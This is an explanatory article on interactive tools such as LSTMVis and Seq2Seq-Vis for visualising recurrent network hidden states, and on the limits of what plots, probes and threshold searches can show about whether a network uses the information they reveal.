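# Interactive visual tools for exploring the hidden states of neural networks, and how their findings are tested

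## What a recurrent network stores and what an analyst can claim about it

A recurrent neural network processes sequences, such as the words of a sentence or the chords of a song. It takes in one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs are good, but nobody chooses or labels what the numbers in the hidden state represent. Interactive visual tools plot these numbers beside the text so that an analyst can pick out a pattern, such as a number that stays high inside quotation marks, and search a large body of text for other places where it recurs. A plot cannot show whether the pattern plays any part in how the network computes its output, which is the question that matters most to anyone who wants to explain the network.

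Jeffrey Elman was already tracing the path of a hidden state through a sentence in 1991, before these tools existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes this early work. The current line of work starts with *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015), which printed passages from *War and Peace* and the Linux source code and coloured each character, from red to blue, by the value of a single number inside the network. A few of those numbers followed quotation marks or the length of a line. This method gives one static picture per number and passage. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool of the same name that lets an analyst mark a phrase and look for others with a similar pattern. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent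 Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes RNNVis, a tool designed to group the numbers, and the words that change them, into clusters.

Transformers, which use all the earlier words directly instead of passing along one running state, have replaced recurrent networks in most language work. Recurrent networks are still a good place to start, because they store what they keep of the past in one or two vectors per layer, and an analyst can record all of it.

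### How the state changes from word to word

The usual test case is a language model, a network that gives a probability to every word that could come next. At step t the network converts the current word to a vector xₜ and combines it with the hidden state from the step before:

hₜ = RNN(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

RNN stands for one function with the same weights at every step. In the plainest version the network multiplies the old state by one matrix and the new word by another, adds the results, and squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1 with the tanh function. To get a prediction out of the state it then computes

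p(next word) = softmax(W hₜ + b)

W has one row for each word in the vocabulary, so W hₜ gives each word a score, and b shifts that score. Softmax exponentiates each score, which makes it positive, then divides by the sum of the exponentials so that the results sum to 1.

Anything about earlier words that affects the next prediction must therefore be present in hₜ in some form, because the formula depends on those words only through hₜ. But hₜ can also contain a lot of information that doesn't affect the prediction, which causes much of the difficulty in interpreting these displays.

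Each number in the vector is a unit, and its value at one step is its activation. Networks often stack several layers, each with its own hidden state, and the top layer's hidden state feeds the softmax.

Plain recurrent networks are hard to train over long distances. The error signal has to travel back through every step, and repeated multiplication tends to shrink it to nothing or blow it up. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, deals with the shrinking by adding a second vector, the cell state cₜ:

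cₜ = f·cₜ₋₁ + i·g

hₜ = o·tanh(cₜ)

The dots mean unit-by-unit multiplication. The letters f, i and o are gates, values between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step from xₜ and hₜ₋₁ using learned weights. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell value is kept, from none at 0 to all at 1. The input gate i sets how much of the candidate g, a value between −1 and 1, is added to the cell. The output gate o sets how much of the cell value passes into the hidden state. As Karpathy and colleagues explain, the plus sign is the important part of the design. Addition passes the error signal back unchanged, so the signal can cross many steps until it reaches a forget gate close to zero.

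Here are invented numbers for one unit of an LSTM as it reads the phrase *said "go home"*. Each quotation mark is a separate input.

| Input | f | i | g | cₜ | o | hₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| said | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| " | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| go | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| home | 0.98 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| " | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

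The cell state starts at zero. At the opening mark, the input gate opens and the cell state rises to 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. Over the next two words, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so the value barely changes. At the closing mark, the forget gate drops to 0.03, which erases nearly all of the value. The gates can do opposite things at the two marks, even though the symbol is the same, because they also depend on the previous hidden state. This unit's hidden state was 0.00 before the opening mark and 0.59 before the closing one.

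The cell state in the cₜ column stays nearly constant (0.81, 0.80, 0.78), while the hidden state in the hₜ column varies (0.33, 0.13, 0.59) because the output gate keeps changing. This is probably part of why Strobelt and colleagues found cell states easier to work with than hidden states. An analyst who plots only hₜ could miss a steady memory.

### Why the numbers are hard to read

That unit is a favorable example. Real networks have hundreds, sometimes thousands, of units per layer. The language models that Ming and colleagues trained for their case studies had two layers, each with 200 to 1,500 units. Strobelt and colleagues report that even their compact line plot becomes hard to take in as a whole beyond about 500 units.

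The order of the units doesn't help either. Swap units 12 and 340, swap the matching rows and columns of every weight matrix, and the network gives exactly the same outputs. So two lines that happen to be neighbours in a heatmap have no special connection, although the eye will readily supply one. (Single units are not an arbitrary choice of what to look at, though. The gates and the tanh act on each unit separately, so a unit is a real part of the computation even if its number is not.)

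The worst difficulty is that the information is spread across units. In their experiments, Ming and colleagues saw that a typical word changes almost every unit, and that a single unit may respond strongly to a whole set of words. Strobelt and colleagues likewise found that in text, single units rarely had a meaning they could name, with a few exceptions such as quotation marks and brackets. This is called a distributed code, and an analyst who examines units one at a time can miss what it stores. For example, two units might have the values (0.1, 0.3) after one singular subject and (0.7, 0.9) after another, but (0.3, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.7) after two plural ones. No threshold on either unit separates singular from plural. The first value minus the second, however, is −0.2 for both singulars and +0.2 for both plurals, so the two units together fully encode the distinction even though a plot of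 either one alone would look like noise.

### Co-variation, decodability and use

So what may an analyst say after finding a pattern? There are three candidate claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is co-variation, which means that a unit's activation changes along with some property of the text, such as being inside a quotation. Decodability means that the property can be read from the states, usually by a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from recorded activations. In the toy example, a probe that learned to subtract would always get grammatical number right. Use, the claim people generally want, means that the network relies on the property to compute its output.

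Being able to decode information from a network's hidden states does not mean that the network uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, points out that early work largely assumed that decodable information was used. The network and the probe learn separately, on different tasks. Once the activations are recorded, the experiment no longer involves the network's own task, so the probe's accuracy measures only what can be decoded from the recordings.

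*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) shows that a probe can read a property from a network's hidden state even when that property was useless for the task the network was trained on. Its networks, some of them LSTMs that read each sentence in both directions, were trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One version was trained only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. A probe on the LSTM's final state still told past from present in new sentences 78.4% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. After training on an equal amount of ordinary data with mixed tenses, the figure was 80.4%.

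These networks started from pretrained word vectors, which already contain a lot of grammatical information, and this explains part of the probe's accuracy. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to 62.9%, compared with 63.9% for ordinary data, so most but not all of the margin over guessing disappeared. The same study also ran a test without natural language. An LSTM received pairs of strings of the letters *a* and *b* and had to decide whether both began with the same letter. Half of the strings, chosen at random, also contained a *c* somewhere after the first letter, but the *c* had no bearing on the task. A probe could still detect it in the network's states well above chance, though less well when the network had fewer units. This suggests that spare capacity is part of why irrelevant information survives.

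In the letter experiment, a probe can decode the presence of a *c* from the states, so the states must vary with it, but using this information would not help the network do its task. Ravichander and colleagues showed that the task does not need the letter, but they did not remove the letter's trace from the states and check whether the answers changed. The *c* could therefore still affect the network's output without improving it.

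*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) tests the effect of removing information from the state of a newer kind of recurrent network, which consists of transformer blocks and improves its answer to a puzzle over repeated rounds. On Sudoku, probes could tell from the network's main state whether the current answer broke a rule, with about 90% accuracy by the last round. Deleting the direction that the probe relied on did no more damage than deleting a random direction, so the network apparently did not depend on it. The network did depend on the state as a whole, since ablating it (overwriting it with zeros) at every round cut the accuracy of the filled cells by 19.3%.

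A network may or may not use the information that a probe can read from it, and Belinkov reviews intervention experiments that found each result. A network may also use information that a probe fails to find. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image transformers that count objects, reports that probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer activations, yet swapping those activations for ones from another image flipped the model's answer. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that the network doesn't use a piece of information, especially when the probe is simple.

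A display of activations can support only a claim of co-variation. The unit that stayed high inside the quotation contributes to each candidate word's score directly, by its activation times one weight in W, and indirectly, through the weights that feed hₜ into the next step's gates and candidate values. If the network had a second unit that read the same inputs through the same weights, but whose outgoing weights were all zero, the two units would have the same activation at every step and identical plots, yet the second would have no influence on the output. A unit with nonzero outgoing weights can also have its contribution cancelled, either by softmax, if it adds the same amount to every word's score, or by another unit with opposite weights. The plot shows neither the weights nor a second run in which somebody changed the unit, so an analyst can't use it to distinguish these cases.

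Strobelt and colleagues found what looked like a pattern for noun phrases with LSTMVis. They wrote that the tool "cannot confirm or deny this type of hypothesis", so they tested it separately. The units' on/off patterns largely separated noun phrases from verb phrases. This is good evidence that the distinction can be decoded from those patterns, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the distinction to predict the next word.

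## Recording the states and displaying them

Before an analyst can plot a network's internal values, someone has to run the trained network over a text and write those values to disk. LSTMVis leaves this work to the user. Strobelt and colleagues kept the display separate from the network so that it would work with models built in any software. The display needs only a series of vectors, one per step, which can be hidden states, cell states or gates from any layer.

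### What to save

The LSTMVis documentation lists three files. One contains the vector for each step, another contains the ID of the word at each step, and the third is a dictionary that maps IDs to words. The vectors and IDs are matched only by position, so row 500 of the vectors must belong to word 500 of the text. A short settings file specifies the layer and the type of vector. Labels such as parts of speech go in a further file, also with one entry per step. It is also wise to keep the network's weights, which are needed to change a unit and run the network again later.

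Saving everything takes a lot of space. Strobelt and colleagues write that their datasets typically have more than a million steps. At four bytes per number, a million steps of one 650-unit vector (the size they used for newspaper text) take 2.6 gigabytes. An LSTM layer computes six vectors of this size at every step: the hidden state, the cell state, three gates and the candidate values. Saving all six for two layers would take about 31 gigabytes, so most analysts will have to choose which vectors or steps to save.

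The cell state is the natural choice for questions about memory. Strobelt and colleagues also preferred it, though they cite only their experience and give no measurements. A recording of cell states leaves out how much of each unit's memory reaches its hidden state. Karpathy and colleagues counted how often each gate was nearly shut (below 0.1) or nearly open (above 0.9), and found no unit whose output gate was consistently one or the other, so this amount changes from step to step. The softmax receives only the top layer's hidden state, which makes that the vector to save for questions about what information is available for the next prediction.

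Gates are worth saving when the analyst wants to know how a value changed, because different gate values can produce the same plot of the cell state. In the worked example of the quotation unit, the cell state fell from 0.78 to 0.02 at the closing mark because the forget gate dropped to 0.03. The network could also have reached 0.02 with the forget gate at 1, by adding a candidate value of −0.84 scaled by an input gate of 0.90.

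Extracting these vectors can take some programming, since fast implementations often don't return them. NeuralHydrology's *CustomLSTM*, a tutorial for a software library used in hydrology, describes an LSTM that is much slower than the library's fast version but gives far more access to the internal values. *tensorflow statereader*, a guide to extracting states for LSTMVis, recommends running the network one word at a time for analysis and using the built-in routine when speed matters. In its sample code, one index determines whether the file contains cell states or hidden states, so a user can easily save the wrong one. Checking the range of the values can reveal the mistake, because hidden states always lie between −1 and 1, while cell states can fall outside that range.

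LSTMVis counts a unit as on when its value reaches a threshold, so a strongly negative value counts as off, even if it is as informative as a strongly positive one. The LSTMVis tools include a script that splits each unit in two, one for the positive part and one for the size of the negative part. This doubles the number of units and the disk space needed to store them.

### Three ways to draw the values

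The simplest display prints the text and colours each character or word by the value of one unit. Karpathy and colleagues coloured characters by tanh(cₜ), from red at −1 to blue at +1. For the quotation unit, the five cell values become 0.00, 0.67, 0.66, 0.65 and 0.02 after tanh. The opening mark and the quoted words would be nearly the same blue, and the word before them and the closing mark would be close to neutral.

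Colouring the text by a unit's value suits a unit that changes rarely and at clear boundaries. The reader sees each change in context, and a page has room for a pattern that lasts many lines. But shades are hard to judge, and tanh makes this worse for large values. A cell state can keep growing, and tanh turns 2 into 0.96 and 4 into 0.999, so a unit that climbed from 2 to 4 over a paragraph would look almost the same shade throughout. The difference barely affects the hidden state at that moment, but it can matter later, because if the forget gate then halves the cell state twice, 2 falls to 0.5 and 4 falls to 1.

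The bigger limitation is that colouring shows one unit at a time. For two layers of 650 units each, an analyst would have to look through 1,300 copies of the same passage. The analyst will naturally publish the few that look good, and readers can't tell how many others the analyst looked at.

A heatmap shows all the units in one picture, with a row for each unit, a column for each step, and colour for the activation. It is good for spotting large patterns. A unit stuck at one value appears as a horizontal stripe, and a step at which many units change together appears as a vertical edge.

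Strobelt and colleagues began with a heatmap, the usual static picture of a recurrent network, but dropped it during a design process that went through seven prototypes. They did so partly because the rows were too small, since 650 rows on a screen 1,080 pixels high get less than two pixels each. They also considered colour a weak way to encode the activation, the most important thing on the screen. Finally, they objected that a heatmap draws attention to the order of the units, which the network does not use. This last problem is probably the worst for interpretation, because it can create false patterns, whereas small rows and weak colours mostly hide real ones. An analyst can sort similar units next to each other, but then the picture also depends on the sorting method.

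They used a parallel coordinates plot instead. This kind of chart gives every variable its own vertical axis and draws each item as a line that crosses the axes at the item's values. Here the items are units and the axes are steps, so the plot looks like an ordinary line chart with the words along the side and one line per unit. It shows values by position, which people judge more accurately than colour. It also gives no unit a fixed neighbour, because each line's position depends only on that unit's values. With a network trained on strings of nested brackets and digits, Strobelt and colleagues could see before selecting anything that most of the change in the cell states happened at the brackets.

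A distributed code is harder to see. The two units in the earlier example separate singular from plural only by the difference between their values. In a chart of only those two lines, a careful reader could notice that the second unit is higher after singulars and the first is higher after plurals, but nobody is likely to notice this among several hundred lines. A heatmap would show it as a slight difference in shade between two rows that may be far apart. With coloured text, the reader would have to compare two printouts word by word.

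Lines also cover each other, especially around zero, where many of the values lie. One prototype had a heatmap behind the lines to show where they were densest, but Strobelt and colleagues removed it to make the plot clearer and fit in more text. They acknowledge that the full plot can still be hard to take in, so an analyst needs a way to cut it down to a few lines. In an early version, the analyst had to drag out a range of values on each axis separately, which was tedious for a phrase of several words and felt detached from the text. In the final version, the analyst sets one threshold and marks the words themselves.

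### Labels and predictions beside the text

A line that stays high over four words means little until the analyst knows what those words have in common. An annotation track helps by showing a label for each step, such as its part of speech, in a row of coloured boxes aligned with the text. The first version of LSTMVis displayed labels only beside the search results. This was not enough for work on DNA, where the network read a stretch of genome and predicted where proteins bind to it, and the dependencies ran over much longer distances than in text. After conversations about these problems, Strobelt and colleagues added zooming and let users put any number of tracks along the main timeline, so that an expert could see the predictions and the true answers next to the activations. One of their examples has seven tracks over the same region, each marking predicted binding sites.

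Requests from users also led to a track that lists the k most probable next words in a language model's predictions at each step. Showing the output beside the states is a small step towards finding out whether the network uses them. If a unit's activation falls at the step where a closing quotation mark drops off the list, the fall may have changed the prediction, or the word the network just read may have changed both. The display looks the same in either case. A short list can also miss real effects, because a word whose probability rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, may still not appear.

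Tracks also influence what an analyst finds. A part-of-speech track makes a unit that responds to nouns stand out at once, while a unit that responds to an unlabelled property still looks like noise.

### Errors in the recording and the display

A plot can show a row of states beside the wrong word. This happens with the default settings of Gehrmann's *lstm.py*, sample code that trains a small language model and saves its states for LSTMVis. To save time, the network processes 20 parts of the text in parallel. The script stores the states for the first word of all 20 parts, then those for the second word of all 20, and so on, but the companion file, *reader.py*, writes the word IDs in normal reading order. In a text of 2,000 words, each part has 100 words, so the second row of states belongs to word 101, but the display would place it at word 2. Setting the number of parallel parts to 1 solves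 the problem.

Scrambling on this scale is easy to notice because neighbouring rows come from unrelated passages, so the lines jump at almost every word. Even a unit that holds its value inside quotations looks random. An analyst may attribute this to the network and wrongly conclude that its units encode nothing.

A slip of one word is harder to catch because the plot still looks orderly. *reader.py* replaces each line break with a marker that counts as a word, so part-of-speech tags prepared without those markers shift by one more place with each line. The code also skips any word outside the training vocabulary, which can shift the tags in the opposite direction on a new text. If the states are one step early, a unit that responds to an opening quotation mark seems to rise on the word before it, as if the network had predicted the mark. Predictions can be misaligned too, because the list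 computed at step t is for word t+1.

The most reliable check is to run a short passage through the network again and compare the new vectors with the stored rows. Comparing file lengths is less reliable because Gehrmann's script works in chunks of 30 steps and drops any remainder, so the files can differ in length even when every row is in the right place. The script also keeps updating the weights while it records, so the last rows come from a slightly different network than the first. By default, the size of the updates has by then fallen to 1/64 of its starting value, so the drift is probably small, but the new vectors are unlikely to match the stored rows exactly.

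Automatic axis scaling can also mislead readers about the size of a change. Strobelt and colleagues added it so that users could switch between data with different ranges, such as recurrent states and the outputs of convolutional layers, which scan a sequence through a short sliding window. If all the values in a layer lie between −0.02 and 0.02, the scaled plot stretches them to full height, and a change of 0.03 looks as large as a change of 1.5 in a layer that runs from −1 to 1. Conversely, one unit with a cell state of 12 squeezes all the others into a narrow band near zero. Readers can spot both problems by checking the numbers on the axis, and they can compare two plots directly if both use the same fixed axis. A fixed axis still can't show whether a small change matters, because a small activation multiplied by a large weight can change the output. Annotation tracks for numerical values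 carry a similar risk. The LSTMVis documentation has users set the colour range by hand, and a range that is too wide hides real differences.

A plot of one layer looks complete, so readers can't tell from it that other layers were left out. Gehrmann's script saves only the first of two layers unless someone edits it. In *Predicting Process Behaviour using Deep Learning* (2016), Evermann, Rehse and Fettke used LSTMVis on a network trained on business process records, and their published view also shows the first layer.

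The first layer of a network may be unrepresentative. Karpathy and colleagues found that the gates in the first layer of their LSTMs mostly took middling values, while gates in the higher layers were often nearly open or nearly shut. They saw this in all their models and could not explain it. They also trained gated recurrent units, which are simpler than LSTMs and have no separate cell state. The first layer of these networks seemed to make little use of its previous hidden state. Anyone who recorded only that layer would see values that mostly reflect the current input, and could wrongly conclude that the whole network had almost no memory.

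The researcher who worked on the DNA model found faults in two layers. One used very few of its units, and the other contained artifacts from a badly aligned convolutional layer. Both observations influenced the design of later experiments.

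## Selecting a pattern and searching for matches

Every search in LSTMVis starts from a guess, for example that some units keep high values throughout a noun phrase such as *the old mill*. The analyst marks the phrase, and LSTMVis identifies the units with high values there and lists other stretches of text where many of the same units have high values. Strobelt and colleagues also tried starting with an overview of all the states and working down to the details, but they found few interpretable patterns in projections and summary statistics of large datasets.

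### Marking a phrase and setting a threshold

The analyst selects a phrase by dragging the mouse across it, which is called brushing, and sets a threshold ℓ, shown on the chart as a dashed red line. A unit is on at a given word if its activation is at least ℓ, and off otherwise. The selected set, S₁, contains the units that are on at every word of the phrase.

Here are invented activations for six units of a network as it reads *near the old mill* and a full stop.

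| Unit | near | the | old | mill | . | Lowest value in *the old mill* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 5 | −0.10 | −0.80 | −0.90 | −0.85 | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A unit is on for the whole phrase exactly when its lowest value there is at least ℓ, so the last column is enough to find S₁. At ℓ = 0.3, S₁ = {1, 3, 4}. Unit 2 is excluded because its value is below ℓ at one word, *old*.

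S₁ depends heavily on where the phrase starts and ends. Adding a word can only remove units from S₁, because each unit must then be on at one more step. If the analyst had started one word earlier, at *near*, units 1 and 4 would have been removed, leaving only unit 3.

Unit 3 is the least interesting of the three because it stays between 0.40 and 0.55 at all five steps, so it may well be on through most of the text. To exclude such units, the analyst can require the selected units to be off at the word just before the phrase, the word just after it, or both. With ℓ still at 0.3, requiring "off before" removes unit 3, which is at 0.45 on *near*. Requiring "off after" as well removes unit 4, which is still at 0.55 on the full stop, and leaves only unit 1.

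Strobelt and colleagues demonstrate these controls on the phrase *a little prince*, where they raise ℓ from 0.3 to 0.6 and then require the units to be off at the neighbouring words. A higher threshold leaves fewer units when there are no off requirements, but it can add units when there are. In the table, raising ℓ to 0.6 while keeping both requirements brings unit 4 back, because its value of 0.55 now counts as off.

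A strip of colour behind the words shows how many of the selected units are on at each nearby word. The analyst can check this before searching the whole text, and can also remove individual units from S₁ by hand.

### Ranking the rest of the text

Strobelt and colleagues define a match as a range of text that would have produced a similar set of on units if the analyst had selected it. For a candidate range from step a to step b, the tool collects

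S₂ = {units with activation ≥ ℓ at every step from a to b}

and compares it with S₁. The main score is |S₁ ∩ S₂|, the number of units in both sets, and higher is better. Ties go to the candidate with the smaller |S₁ ∪ S₂|, the number of units in either set. S₁ is the same for every candidate, so a smaller union means fewer additional units, that is, units that are on in the candidate but not in S₁. Length, b − a, breaks any ties that remain. Strobelt and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the union, so that small values rank high, but not in front of the length, which suggests that longer ranges win.

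If the analyst requires the selected units to be off before the phrase, the same condition applies to the candidates, so S₂ leaves out any unit that is on at step a − 1.

Suppose the text contains three other phrases. The next table, also invented, gives the lowest value of each unit over each phrase.

| Phrase | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her new coat | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.05 |
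| a long winter | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 | −0.70 | 0.40 |
| walked slowly home | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.30 |

At ℓ = 0.3, with no off requirements, the on-sets are {1, 3, 4} for *her new coat*, {1, 3, 4, 6} for *a long winter* and {1, 3} for *walked slowly home*. Both noun phrases share all three units with S₁, and *her new coat* ranks first because it has no additional units. The verb phrase shares only two and comes last, so the ranking fits the guess about noun phrases so far.

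However, the rule favours short ranges, because shortening a range can only add units to its on-set. Part of a phrase therefore always shares at least as many units with S₁ as the whole phrase does. In the first table, *the old* has the on-set {1, 3, 4}, the same as the full selection, and *old* alone has {1, 3, 4, 6}, which ties with *a long winter* on both counts. As a result, single words and fragments can displace complete phrases in the results. LSTMVis has a histogram of match lengths to help with this, and clicking a bar limits the results to that length.

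Strobelt's *lstm_server.py*, the released server program, passes the search function the selected units, the threshold, a phrase length, the off requirements and a few other settings. It doesn't pass the words the analyst marked, so two different phrases that select the same units, with the same settings, get the same matches. This is useful because a search that also compared the words would return similar phrases whatever the network's units encoded.

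A text of a million steps contains about 500 billion possible ranges, too many to score while an analyst waits. Strobelt and colleagues score only ranges where some minimum number of the units in S₁ are on. They find these ranges with run-length encoding, which stores the start and length of each unbroken run instead of a value for every step. For example, if unit 1 is on from step 103 to 110, unit 3 from 105 to 120 and unit 4 from 90 to 107, three entries replace dozens of values. Units 1 and 4 overlap from step 103 to 107, units 1 and 3 from 105 to 110, and all three from 105 to 107. If the minimum is two units, every range the program needs to score in this part of the text lies inside one of these overlaps, so it can ignore the rest.

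LSTMVis lists the 50 best matches, one per row. A heatmap beside them shows how many of the selected units are on at each word, and further heatmaps can show labels such as parts of speech. The analyst can also apply any heatmap's colours to the background of the matched words. If the colour starts and stops at the same kind of word across rows, the units probably follow something with clear boundaries.

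### How much the threshold matters

In LSTMVis, the analyst sets one threshold for all units. In the invented example, even a small change to this threshold reorders the matches.

| Phrase | ℓ = 0.30 | ℓ = 0.38 | ℓ = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the old mill (S₁) | {1, 3, 4} | {1, 3, 4} | {1, 4} |
| her new coat | {1, 3, 4}, 1st | {1, 3, 4}, 1st | no units, 3rd |
| a long winter | {1, 3, 4, 6}, 2nd | {1, 4, 6}, 3rd | {1, 4}, 1st |
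| walked slowly home | {1, 3}, 3rd | {1, 3}, 2nd | {1, 3}, 2nd |

At a threshold of 0.38, S₁ is the same as before, so an analyst who watched only the selection would see no change. But unit 3 falls as low as 0.35 in *a long winter*, so that phrase now shares two units with S₁ instead of three. This ties it with *walked slowly home* on shared units, but it has more additional units because unit 6 is still on, so the verb phrase moves into second place.

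At a threshold of 0.60, unit 3 also drops out of S₁. *A long winter* now has the same on-set as the selection and ranks first. *Her new coat*, the best match at both lower thresholds, has no units on, so the candidate filter would discard it before ranking. An analyst who searched only at 0.60 would have much less reason to believe the noun-phrase guess than one who searched only at 0.30, even though the network and text are the same.

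The change at 0.38 comes entirely from unit 3, whose value barely varied around the original phrase. If the analyst removes unit 3 from S₁, both noun phrases share units 1 and 4 with the selection and have one additional unit each, so they tie for first place. It helps to find out which unit caused a change in the ranking before interpreting the change.

A single threshold also works better for some units than for others. At ℓ = 0.3, a unit that switches cleanly between 0 and 0.2 never counts as on, even if its changes closely match the text. A unit that stays near 0.8 is always on, so every selection includes it. Cell states can make this problem worse because their values have no fixed upper limit.

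As a precaution, analysts can repeat the search at several thresholds and distrust a pattern that appears at only one. LSTMVis stores all of a view's settings in its web address, so analysts can publish the link with a pattern, and readers can check it at other thresholds.

### Patterns the search leaves out

Unit 5 is arguably the clearest marker of the selected phrase. Its value is −0.10 on the words either side of the phrase and −0.80 or lower on the phrase's three words. But negative values count as off, so a candidate match gets no more credit when unit 5 makes the same drop than when it stays near zero. The LSTMVis script solves this problem by splitting each unit into a positive and a negative part. The negative part of unit 5 then has the values 0.80, 0.90 and 0.85 over the phrase, so it is included in S₁ at any threshold up to 0.80.

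Unit 6 climbs from 0.05 to 0.45 to 0.90 over the phrase. It might reflect how close the phrase is to its noun, but it's off at *the*, so it never enters S₁. The analyst could include it by marking only *old mill*, but the search would then no longer test what happens at the first word. Whatever range the analyst marks, a single selection can't describe one unit turning on just as another turns off, because the same on/off rule applies to every selected unit.

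The search also discards the size of an activation. At ℓ = 0.3, both 0.31 and 0.99 count as on, while 0.29 counts as off. If a unit encodes position in a phrase by falling from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.5, it counts as on throughout, just like a unit that stays at 0.9, and the difference has no effect on the ranking.

In a large network, the weak penalty for additional units could matter more than any of this. Additional units only break ties, so a candidate that shares all three units of S₁ and has 200 others on will rank above one that shares two and has no others on, even though finding three particular units among 203 isn't very surprising. The Jaccard index, a common measure of overlap that divides the size of the intersection by the size of the union, would reverse the order. It gives the first candidate 3/203, or about 0.015, and the second 2/3.

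The search also returns at most 50 results. If S₁ is small, thousands of ranges may share all of its units, and the tiebreaks determine which ones the analyst sees. These ranges tend to have few other units on and are probably long, so they aren't a fair sample. If 45 of the 50 are noun phrases, the analyst can't conclude that 90% of all the matches are.

### Refining or rejecting a hypothesis

Strobelt and colleagues intend the match list as evidence for or against the analyst's guess, and they count rejecting the guess as one way of refining it. In practice, the analyst has to look for another explanation that fits the same matches.

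At ℓ = 0.3, the top matches in the invented search were *her new coat* and *a long winter*, which fits the idea that the units respond to noun phrases. But these phrases, like the selection, all begin with a determiner (a word such as *the*, *a* or *her*), so the units may instead turn on at a determiner and stay on for a few words regardless of what follows. The analyst could test this by using LSTMVis's word search to find a noun phrase without a determiner, such as *old mills*, and checking whether units 1, 3 and 4 are on there. If they are off, the analyst can narrow the hypothesis to noun phrases that begin with a determiner, but if they are on, a determiner can't be the whole explanation. Strobelt and colleagues report that the matches in their own noun-phrase example started with different words, which makes it less likely that the units were responding to one particular opening word.

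The heatmap of shared units can help the analyst correct the boundaries of the selection. If the selected units are already active one word before the matched range in most matches, the pattern probably starts earlier than the analyst thought.

The match list shows only places where the units are on, so it can reveal matches that aren't noun phrases, but not noun phrases where the units are off. If the units came on in only one noun phrase out of ten, all 50 matches could still be noun phrases, and the hypothesis would look well supported. To find the failures, the analyst has to use the words or labels to collect a set of noun phrases, without looking at the activations, and count how many have the units on.

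Repeatedly refining a search gives the analyst many results to choose from. Five thresholds, four combinations of the off requirements and three ways of drawing the phrase boundary allow 60 possible searches for a single phrase. The tidiest of the 60 match lists will make the pattern look stronger than it is, even if the analyst made each adjustment for a sensible reason. It helps to write down the guess, and what would count against it, before opening the match list, and to report the settings that gave poor results.

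Selecting units automatically would remove some of these choices. Strobelt and colleagues tested methods that reduce the number of dimensions or prune units, but left them out of the tool because the results became harder to interpret once users lost the direct connection to the data. That seems reasonable for a tool meant to suggest hypotheses, but it means that a good-looking match list depends on the analyst's judgment as well as on the network.

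### Searching by nearest neighbours

Another approach drops the threshold and compares whole vectors. *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) does this for networks that turn one sequence into another, such as translation systems. An encoder converts the source sentence into a series of vectors, and a decoder with its own state writes the translation one word at a time. At each step, attention weights set how much each source word contributes. Seq2Seq-Vis stores the states from 50,000 training sentences. For any state in a new sentence, it finds the 20 closest stored states and lists the sentences they belong to.

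The dot product measures how close two states are by multiplying their vectors unit by unit and adding the results. This avoids several limitations of threshold matching. If unit 5 is at −0.9 in one state and −0.8 in another, the product is +0.72, so the shared negative activation counts in favour of the match. An activation of 0.9 counts for more than one of 0.4, and there is no threshold ℓ to choose.

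The dot product can give large vectors high scores even when they are not very similar to the query. For a query of (0.5, 0.1), an identical stored vector scores 0.26, but (0.9, 0.9) scores 0.54. Scaling all vectors to the same length first removes this effect.

A bigger drawback for an analyst with a specific hypothesis is that a neighbour search measures distance over every unit. If three units out of 650 track noun phrases while most of the others track the current word, the nearest neighbours will mostly be other uses of that word. LSTMVis lets the analyst isolate the three units and follow them over a whole phrase, whereas a neighbour search in Seq2Seq-Vis compares single steps. A search could combine the two methods by measuring distance over the selected units only.

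The intended users of Seq2Seq-Vis rejected the line charts of LSTMVis as too noisy for their purposes. Strobelt and colleagues tried showing how close the neighbours were at each word, but dropped this because the values varied little and didn't help anyone form a hypothesis. Without these values, the list always contains 20 sentences and looks the same whether the neighbours are near or far.

Strobelt and colleagues give the example of a network that converts dates such as *March 21, 2000* into numbers, one character at a time. At the letter *a* in *May*, the neighbours were split almost equally between *May* and *March*. They took this to mean that the network had not yet distinguished the two months. That is plausible, since both begin with *Ma*, but an even split shows only that the month has little effect on overall closeness. A small, consistent difference in a few units could still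 separate the months without changing which neighbours are found.

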